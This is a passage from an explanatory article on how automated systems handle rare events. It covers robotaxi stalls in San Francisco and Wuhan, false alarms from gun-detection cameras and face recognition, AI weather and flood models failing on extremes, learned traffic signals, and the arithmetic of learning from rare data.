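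Markey also asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Delays that short seem unlikely to explain the agent's mistake, since the bus was standing still with its signals on, though the NTSB has not yet determined the cause. A company could require a second agent to confirm any "no" beside a school bus. That would catch some mistakes but double the work for each question.

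### How many staff a fleet needs

The amount of help each car needs matters because a few people serve many cars. In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help per hour. That makes 1,000 minutes of work an hour, and since one person can supply 60, about 17 staff would be fully occupied. If something then happens across the city and each car needs a minute of help every two minutes, half the cars need attention at any moment, which takes 500 staff. The original 17 would need almost an hour to answer each car once.

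When one event raises every car's chance of needing help, 500 cars can need it at once. A company that treated the requests as independent would never plan for this. If each car has a 1-in-60 chance of needing help at a given moment, whatever the other cars are doing, the average number needing help is 16.7 and the standard deviation is about 4. Thirty staff would then be enough at almost any time, and 500 requests would be practically impossible, at about 120 standard deviations above the average.

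A larger fleet needs fewer staff per car on ordinary days, which hides the problem of a citywide event. With 10,000 cars and independent requests, an average of 167 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of 13, so about 210 staff would be enough. That is a reserve of about a quarter above the average, compared with nearly 80% for the smaller fleet. But the citywide event now requires 5,000 people.

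### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the affected area. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, though, a car requested confirmation from remote assistance before crossing and waited at the junction for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, when it had far fewer cars.

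Waymo (2026) set out the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed down, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

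The city noticed trouble earlier, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of itself and the police, fire and emergency departments. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. From about 3 pm, emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. The filing doesn't explain why the car at the substation had stopped, and the cause may have been unrelated to the traffic signals. But an operator that monitors only the total volume of requests can miss a single car that is blocking emergency crews.

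At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th streets, but a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32, firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue in Chinatown, and the city sent driverless-car companies a message to avoid the area, then another five minutes later. A Waymo car still blocked the avenue and delayed one of the fire units. A dispatcher who called about it at 5:43 was still on hold at 5:53.

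By then Mayor Daniel Lurie had started texting Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, quotes a 5:46 pm message about a car that was keeping a fire engine from Grant Avenue. Like remote assistance, the hotline had too few people for the number of calls. Dispatchers made 31 calls totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, and one person spent 53 minutes on the line. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on June 8, 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

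The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars remain on the streets after rides are cancelled because each one still has to find a place to park or drive back to its depot through the same dark junctions. At 8:24 pm, Mawakana told Lurie that all the reported locations were clear.

### Counting the stalled cars

Waymo reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 hearing also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is almost certainly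 the number of stops.

The figure of 1,593 stops overstates the effect of the dark signals, because Waymo says it includes stops caused by traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour. The city recorded 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymo cars blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city's list is too short, because emergency calls were up by about 40% that day and the staff who might have recorded a stalled robotaxi had more urgent work. The number of stops that obstructed someone probably lies between 42 and 1,593.

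### Why the cars asked, and what Waymo changed

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo in the Chronicle, saying the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to go without confirmation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, instead wanted backup for remote operations. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports her view that the federal government should regulate those operations.

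The checks had a purpose, though Riggs's remedy is attractive. Suppose, using invented figures, that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that the software also mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. Half of the signals that look dark would then be working, and a car that treated one as a four-way stop might pull out in front of drivers with a green light, so it makes sense to ask a person. If a blackout had put out nine signals in ten, only about one in 90,000 apparently dark signals would be working, and asking would be almost pointless.

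As its main fix, Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the context they need and reduces their requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so staff can act sooner. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. Its representatives would not say when it would have more capacity or how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

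These changes should help in the next power cut. A different emergency could still overload the staff, as Independence Day showed.

### The Fourth of July

The emergency provisions of California's new rules took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When officials close off an emergency zone electronically, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

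Three days later, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic afterwards, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. At one junction, a line of Waymo cars sat behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and human drivers were slow to realise they would have to overtake the whole line, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion.

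Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that the manual overrides for public safety staff had reportedly not worked as designed. His letter, quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), also asks for proof that robotaxi fleets can handle large-scale incidents. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped here, because the signals were not the problem.

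Failures can also spread through a line of waiting cars. Waiting behind a stopped vehicle is usually right, since it is probably in a queue. But if that vehicle is waiting for help, the second car becomes another obstruction, and so does the third. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noticed robotaxis blocking each other during the December blackout. Staff may have to free particular cars first to release the others, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

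### Wuhan

The closest parallel outside the United States happened in Wuhan, China. On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars were affected, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

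A hundred days later, 凤凰网科技's Chinese commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) attributed the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud computers. On this account, the loss triggered the cars' "minimal risk" strategy, and they stopped where they were. One passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road. The emergency button and the phone in the rear screen brought no effective help, and traffic police eventually rescued the passenger. The explanation of the cause is a journalist's, not an official finding. Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* appeared in April.

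If the explanation is right, Wuhan's cars failed because they lost their connection, whereas San Francisco's, by Waymo's account, could send requests for help but had to wait for people to answer them. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to manage with its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China's robotaxi authorisations were back in force by late July.

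One disaster could cause both problems at once. The San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though Waymo's filing does not mention lost connections. An earthquake would probably knock out traffic signals, block roads and cut communications within the same minute. After the blackout, Koopman argued that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

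All of these events break the assumption that failures are independent, which many safety estimates based on mileage also rely on. The cars share software, remote staff, a network and streets, so even a company with 800 cars in a city can, for some purposes, have a single point of failure.

### Is stopping always safe?

Stopping is often the best choice for a single car in an unclear situation. The Waymo car in Austin would have done no harm by waiting until the bus folded its stop arms. A wrong guess at a dark junction could kill somebody, while waiting a minute usually causes only a short delay.

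The danger of a stop depends on where it happens and how long it lasts. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos that show other vehicles running into some of the stationary cars, although police reported no injuries. A stop can also harm people far from the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. Moving to a safer place has its own risks. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had already stopped, and did the worst damage while trying to pull over.

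The California State Assembly's overview cites a finding that 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This is weak evidence that unexpected braking causes crashes, because people also rear-end cars that brake for good reasons, and the percentage doesn't measure how often these crashes happen. The state's new reporting rules should produce better data. When a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it, the company must report the road's speed limit, how long the car was stopped, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks. The company must also report whether several of its cars were stuck at once.

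The remaining option is to withdraw the fleet before the trouble starts. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service on November 18, 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that five days later it paused before the next storm. An early pause lets the cars reach their depots while the roads are still passable, but it depends on a forecast, and substation fires and earthquakes give little warning.

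Keeping driverless cars away from major events also leaves passengers without a ride when they may need one most. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport technology, told ABC7 San Francisco that this approach could work for a while in some situations, but not permanently. Smith said a janitor still has to get home in the middle of the night, and an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

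## How do rare events defeat city alarms, forecasts and traffic control?

A company that withdraws its robotaxis before a storm depends on a weather forecast, and forecasting models also have trouble with rare events. Rare events cause problems for the software that times traffic signals and the cameras used to detect weapons too, and for alarms the problem is mostly arithmetic.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

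Suppose a school system's cameras take 10 million images, one of which shows a weapon. The detector flags 99% of images that show a weapon (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless images. It will almost certainly flag the weapon, but it will also flag about 100 harmless images, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among everything the detector examines. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

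s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave ten false alarms for each true one. But if one image in 100,000 showed a weapon, about half of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The detector classifies 99.999% of the images correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, with only one mistake in 10 million images. Counting each image separately is also a simplification, because a camera takes many images of the same person. The software can wrongly flag the same odd object several times, but it also gets several chances to detect a real gun.

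### A bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, four students were eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. At 7:04 pm, Omnilert, a system that searches school camera footage for guns, issued an alert about one of them, a 16-year-old. Two school safety managers and a police representative reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct, and the first patrol officer arrived at 7:23.

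The students sued in November 2026. In their complaint, they say that eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers handcuffed all four boys on their knees and found no weapon.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, not just to the bag, according to The Banner, a local news outlet. The student was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. As in many long-tail scenarios, ordinary elements had combined in an unusual way.

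Omnilert replied that the system had worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people for review. Its spokesperson told The Banner that most people would take the object in the image for a gun, even knowing it wasn't one. The student saw the image and said the object looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert's defence is reasonable for the software, whose job is to send doubtful images to a person. But it is weaker for the whole arrangement of software, reviewers, phones and police, which put armed officers in front of a teenager 17 minutes after three people had cleared the alert.

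The inspector general's figures give a rough idea of how few flags lead to a police call. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. Of the alerts sent to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 initial flags would produce 400 alerts for the schools and fewer than four calls to the police. The students' lawsuit counts the other 99% of alerts as false positives, which overstates the errors because some of those alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

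The real system also raises far fewer false alarms than the hypothetical one. If software checked one image per second from each of the district's 7,000 cameras for seven hours a day, it would examine about 176 million images daily. At one false alarm per 100,000 images, it would raise about 1,760 false alarms a day. The real system sent Baltimore County's staff thousands of alerts in two years.

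According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. A score that is accurate on the training images can be far too high in a schoolyard, where guns are much rarer. If half of the training images showed guns, a score of 90% would mean that a gun is nine times as likely as something else to produce an image like this one. If only one schoolyard image in 10 million shows a gun, multiplying those odds by nine gives a probability of about nine in 10 million. Omnilert's training mix is not public, so the true correction could be much smaller, but a score has to account for how common guns are where the camera is installed.

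### What reviewers add, and what cameras miss

Human review is the usual answer to false alarms. A reviewer who dismisses 99 of every 100 false alarms would reduce the hypothetical detector's 100 to one. But reviewers also make mistakes. ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, has analysts confirm each detection before it notifies anyone, yet Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that a Florida middle school locked down over the instrument.

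Adding people can even make matters worse. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and any of them could have passed it to the police after it was cancelled. The inspector general found that anyone who opened the image on a phone and zoomed in on the hand could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the grounds. In Charles County, another Maryland district that uses the same software, alerts go only to the security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, told The Banner that it had had no false positives and that principals are not security experts. Baltimore County has retrained its staff and says it will adopt the inspector general's recommendations.

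A detector can also miss the kind of event it was built to detect. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old student. The school was running Omnilert's gun-detection software, but the company told Undark (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026) that the shooter had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running it. Sensitivity in use is therefore the chance that a suitable camera has a view of the gun, multiplied by the chance that the software then detects it. If cameras get a clear view of half the guns, a detector that is 99% sensitive in the laboratory catches about half of them.

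Schools see too few real guns to measure a detector's sensitivity from experience. A detector that misses 45% of guns still has about a 1 in 20 chance of catching five out of five, and a school district may wait years for five cases. Staged tests with replica guns can supply more cases, but only in the poses and lighting that the testers think of.

Training examples are also scarce in other kinds of city transport monitoring. Pang, Sabir and Ashraf (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Understanding and Managing Transportation Behavior in Sustainable Smart Cities*, describe software for detecting taxis with an unregistered driver and long-distance coaches that stop where they shouldn't. Such violations are rare, and an inspector has to verify each one before it can be used for training. A coach may also stop and leave between two GPS readings. They recommend treating the software's output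 as a reason to inspect and leaving the final judgement to people.

### The same software on two sets of faces

Live face recognition is easier to assess than gun detection because London's police publish counts for it. A camera captures passers-by's faces, and software converts each face into a set of numbers and compares that set with the sets for people on a watchlist. If the match is close enough, the software alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist has about 17,000 names, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). In the year to September 2025, its cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, or about one per 300,000. Deployments in the same period led to 962 arrests, as the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition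 alerts'* reports.

Two recent facial recognition trials come close to a natural experiment on base rates. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used fixed cameras in Croydon, a part of south London it chose for its high crime rate. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and contributed to 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. In February 2026, the British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that by the end of the trial they had scanned over half a million faces, also with one false alert, but had made no arrests.

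Both forces use NeoFace software from the Japanese company NEC, as Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* confirms for the stations. The false-alarm rates were about the same, though each trial had only one false alarm to base a rate on. Yet an alert in Croydon was almost always right, while the only alert from the first 330,000 faces at the stations was wrong. Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called those interim figures laughable in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The figures show little benefit for the police or the people scanned, but they don't show that the software is worse at stations. Probably very few people on the transport police's list walked past. The cameras may also have missed some who did, and the published totals can't distinguish between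 these explanations.

Base rates also complicate comparisons over time. The share of the Metropolitan Police's alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to SW Londoner. Better software may explain much of this, but a force can also lower the share by scanning streets where more wanted people walk.

Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black. Ten is a small sample, but how likely this result is by chance depends on the share of black people among those who passed the cameras. If half the faces belonged to black people, eight or more out of ten would come up by chance about once in 18 times. If a fifth did, it would happen about once in 13,000 times. Interpreting a count of false alerts by race therefore requires a count of all the faces by race.

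The Metropolitan Police reply that trained officers review every alert and that no false alert has led to an arrest. But after a wrong match in 2024, officers held Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for 30 minutes and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. In April 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge by Thompson and Big Brother Watch and ruled the technology's use lawful.

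### Forecasting weather outside the record

A weather forecast can correctly predict that a storm will come but underestimate its strength. Conventional forecasts solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, then repeats that step to forecast days ahead. It is much faster and, on average, often more accurate. But a city most needs warning of weather it has never had. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) uses the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is plausible but has not yet been observed.

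Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on global weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had the data without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest classes. Two more were each missing these storms from just one region, the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then had each version forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

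All the versions forecast global weather about equally well overall. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately and made them too weak, a failure that the average score did not reveal. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, and the physics of strong storms is largely the same, but it did not extrapolate from the weaker storms to the stronger ones.

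The versions trained without strong storms in just one ocean basin did better, with some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This result was not guaranteed, since a model's inputs indicate which ocean a storm is in, and the model could have learned separate rules for each. It suggests that a model can have some skill at forecasting an event that is new to a city if its training data include similar events from other places.

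The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 dropped roughly twice as much rain as the highest amount for that region in the training data of two AI weather models, GraphCast and FuXi. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that GraphCast forecast the storm accurately eight days ahead, while FuXi forecast too little rain. They attribute GraphCast's success to similar storms in other regions, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

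Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026) that Europe's leading conventional model beat several AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer models, which assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, and scored the whole range against what happened in 178 tropical cyclones. The results were more encouraging: the two models in operational use improved on the conventional forecast by a larger percentage near cyclones than across the globe. But most cyclones resemble others in the record, so a good result over 178 of them does not rule out a poor one on a storm stronger than any before.

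A storm can also be unusual because of the path it takes. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an AI model whose developers had presented two intense typhoons as evidence that it could handle extremes. Overall, Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of storms from 2020 to 2024 better than conventional models did, but it did worse than them on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. An error in the predicted path can matter more to a city than an error in wind speed, because officials use the predicted path to decide who should evacuate.

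Hakim and Agrawal generate more test cases by taking a real storm and using a weather model to search for small changes in its initial conditions that would have made it far worse. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but with such changes the simulated storm turned west, much as Hurricane Sandy did before it struck the American coast in 2012. Its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's, which indicates a stronger storm. Planners can use these storms in drills, but the storms are only as realistic as the weather model.

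### From rain to flooded streets

Even a perfect rain forecast is only half of a flood warning. Another model has to convert the rain into river flow, and many recent ones are long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which summarise the preceding weather in a set of numbers. Each of these numbers, h, stays between −1 and 1. The model multiplies each by a fixed weight, w, and adds a constant, c:

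flow = c + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Because no h can exceed 1, the forecast cannot exceed c plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, if c is 0 and there are 64 weights of size 1, the highest possible forecast is 64, however hard it rains.

In *Unveiling the Limits of Deep Learning Models in Hydrological Extrapolation Tasks* (2025), Baste, Klotz and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict river flow in 196 Swiss catchments, then gave it increasingly extreme artificial rainstorms. The model could not predict a flow above 73 millimetres a day (the depth of water if spread over the whole catchment), although its training data included flows of up to 183. As the storms grew, it also predicted that a smaller share of the rain would run off, whereas saturated ground normally sheds a larger share. A bigger network and more varied data helped, but did not guarantee a sensible forecast.

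LSTMs can nevertheless predict serious floods well. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), by a group led by Google researchers, compared an LSTM with a leading international warning system. The LSTM's forecasts five days ahead were about as reliable as the older system's same-day estimates, or more so. It also predicted floods that occur about once in five years about as well as the older system predicted yearly ones.

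The two results cover events of different severity. A gauge with a 40-year record has probably measured about eight five-year floods. A hundred-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, so about two in three such gauges would have recorded none. Training on thousands of rivers at once partly makes up for this lack of examples, as data from other ocean basins did for cyclones.

Both studies also deal with rivers, but many city floods begin when a cloudburst overwhelms the drains. These floods can develop within an hour and depend on details such as a blocked grating, and most streets have no gauge to record the water's depth. A citywide warning may be correct without identifying the underpass where a robotaxi will drive into the water.

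### Traffic signals trained in simulation

Older traffic signals run on fixed timetables or simple rules. Researchers train a learned controller by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. At each step, the controller receives information such as the length of the queue on each approach and which approach has a green light. It then keeps the current lights or switches them. The reward might be minus the number of waiting cars, so shorter queues score higher.

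In a common version, the controller estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. Training pushes each estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the last term is the value of the best action available there. The factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A switch to green for a side street may lengthen the main queue at first but pay off half a minute later, and the formula lets the controller take account of that. Training needs a very large number of attempts, many of them terrible, so researchers run it in a traffic simulator.

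A controller trained this way has learned what works with simulated traffic and sensors. If a real sensor fails and reports an empty road, nothing prompts the controller to give that approach a green light. Its reward is also calculated from the sensor readings, so the growing queue does not lower it. A rule might force a ten-second green after every two minutes of red. But if ten cars arrive each minute and five get through on each green, the queue grows by almost 17 cars per cycle and passes 200 within half an hour. A fixed timetable would have given the approach its usual green despite the failed sensor.

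When a road is closed, cars queue for an exit they can't use, and a controller that treats long queues as a sign of demand may waste extra green time on them. After a concert or football match, the queue may stretch beyond the last sensor, so the controller can't distinguish 50 waiting cars from 500. Separate hardware normally prevents a signal from showing green in two conflicting directions, so the likely harm from all three failures is delay. Delay can still hold up an ambulance or tempt drivers to run a red light they think is broken.

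*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) uses simulation to examine how learned controllers cope with surges in demand from special events, incidents that reduce a road's capacity, and failed sensors. It also proposes designs to limit the effects. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) compares leading controllers on more realistic road layouts. It finds that earlier methods that had performed well in their own tests were not robust when the sensors or the junction layout changed. Controllers need at least this robustness, because real junctions differ in both respects even in normal conditions. Both studies are several years old and took place in simulation, so they show a weakness in the method but not how often a city's signals fail.

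### Three shortages and the missing records

Alarms have too few real events to learn from, forecasts have to predict values more extreme than any on record, and traffic signals meet conditions that were not in their training. These problems have different remedies. A gun-detection company can reduce false alarms by using more of the plentiful footage of ordinary school days. FourCastNet learned about Category 5 storms from strong storms in another ocean, but not from ordinary weather. Engineers can easily add road closures and broken sensors to a traffic simulator if they think of them.

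The systems also differ in how easily anyone can discover their mistakes. Weather forecasting errors are the easiest to find, because agencies around the world measure the weather and outsiders can score every forecast against those measurements. The people affected by a camera's false alarm can see the mistake, but usually nobody learns about a missed face or a gun that stays in a bag. Traffic control errors are also hard to spot, because the delays from a badly timed signal look like ordinary congestion.

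Gun detection and traffic signals have the fewest public records of failures. Jacobs reports that ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or false alarms, and the Florida district with the clarinet would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a real threat. ZeroEyes told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but that total does not separate the two or count false alarms. Baltimore County's percentages became public only because the inspector general investigated after complaints. American carmakers have to report safety defects to a federal regulator, but there seems to be no comparable public register for learned traffic signals, so a city would probably have to ask another city how its signals behaved during a flood or a stadium evacuation.

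## Why does more data shrink the tail so slowly?

Driverless-car companies have far better records of rare events than school districts or traffic departments do, because their cars log every mile. But even companies with large fleets learn about the tail slowly, partly because of arithmetic.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of dangerous event and each happens once in a billion miles. Together they produce one event every 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, roughly what Waymo's did in early 2026, would encounter about 40 a week. After 271 million miles, or about 16 months, it would have encountered about 2,700 events. Allowing for repeats, these would cover only about 24% of the kinds.

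The share of kinds that the fleet has met at least once after m miles is

1 − e^(−m/M),

where M is the billion miles between events of the same kind and e is about 2.718. Progress slows down because repeats become more common. The fleet would need 14 years to meet 95% of the kinds and 22 years to meet 99%, and by then the streets would have produced new ones.

### Zipf's law

Real events differ in how rare they are. Zipf's law describes how frequency often falls with rank. In a long English text, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, and the tenth about a tenth as often. In the general form, the probability of the i-th most common kind of event is proportional to 1/i^b. A smaller b gives a heavier tail. If b is 2, the hundredth kind is 10,000 times rarer than the first, but if b is 1.25, it is only about 316 times rarer.

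Under Zipf's law a fleet meets the common kinds quickly and then slows down. After T observations, it has probably met most kinds with a probability above 1/T, which are roughly the first T^(1/b) on the list. For b above 1, the combined probability of everything further down shrinks in proportion to

T^(−(b − 1)/b).

Halving the probability of meeting something new takes four times as much data if b is 2, and 32 times as much if b is 1.25. None of the work discussed below measures b for dangerous events on the road, so these figures illustrate the problem but don't show how bad it is.

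### Fixing one surprise at a time

By similar arithmetic, fixing the problems found in testing may improve safety only slightly. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, gives the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of them. Koopman calculates that fixing all of those would raise the average distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

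Suppose the safety target is 10 million miles between surprises. The engineers then have to fix 90% of the 100,000 kinds of surprise, and encountering that many takes about 230 billion miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week would need 1,100 years to cover that distance, and a fleet 100 times as large would need 11 years.

This calculation is too optimistic in assuming that every fix works. Koopman warns in a recent essay on edge cases that retraining may fail to correct a bad habit, and suspects that end-to-end models make such habits harder to remove. On the other hand, the calculation understates progress by assuming that each fix helps with only one kind of surprise. Koopman had already accepted in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that engineers could generalise from the cases they had seen to whole classes of unusual situation. On Koopman's account, a company doesn't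 have to catch every kind of surprise, only enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

### The curse of rarity

A model may also learn very little from a rare event that is in its data. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called parameters. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error on each example, and averages the results. This average is called the gradient:

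g = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n,

where y₁ is the change that would suit the first example, and so on. The batch is only a sample, so g differs somewhat from the change that would suit all driving.

Henry Liu of the University of Michigan and Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University coined the term "curse of rarity" for the problem that arises when only a tiny share of examples carries useful information. Their paper *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) divides examples into ordinary and safety-critical ones, and assumes that the changes from ordinary examples average out to zero. It compares g, which averages the changes from all examples, with an estimate that replaces every ordinary example's contribution with zero. Both estimates are right on average, but g is much noisier. If critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, and the typical size of a change is the same for both groups,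 the variance of g is at least 1/ρ times that of the other estimate.

At one critical example in a million, the variance is therefore at least a million times as large, and only a batch a million times bigger would bring it down to the same level. With batches of 1,000, about 999 batches in every 1,000 would contain no critical example at all. They would still move the parameters, but only at random as far as the rare event is concerned. (Liu and Feng describe the growth in variance as exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten. In terms of probability, the variance doubles when the event becomes half as likely.)

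Setting the ordinary examples aside removes their noise, but somebody still has to collect a million examples to get each critical one, and then recognise it. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that the critical set should include near misses, since a model also needs examples of getting out of trouble. Recognising these is harder than searching for crashes. Unbalanced data is often handled by giving rare classes more weight, but Liu and Feng write that existing methods usually cope with ratios up to about 1,000 to 1, while safety-critical perception often involves more than a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer critical events to learn from.

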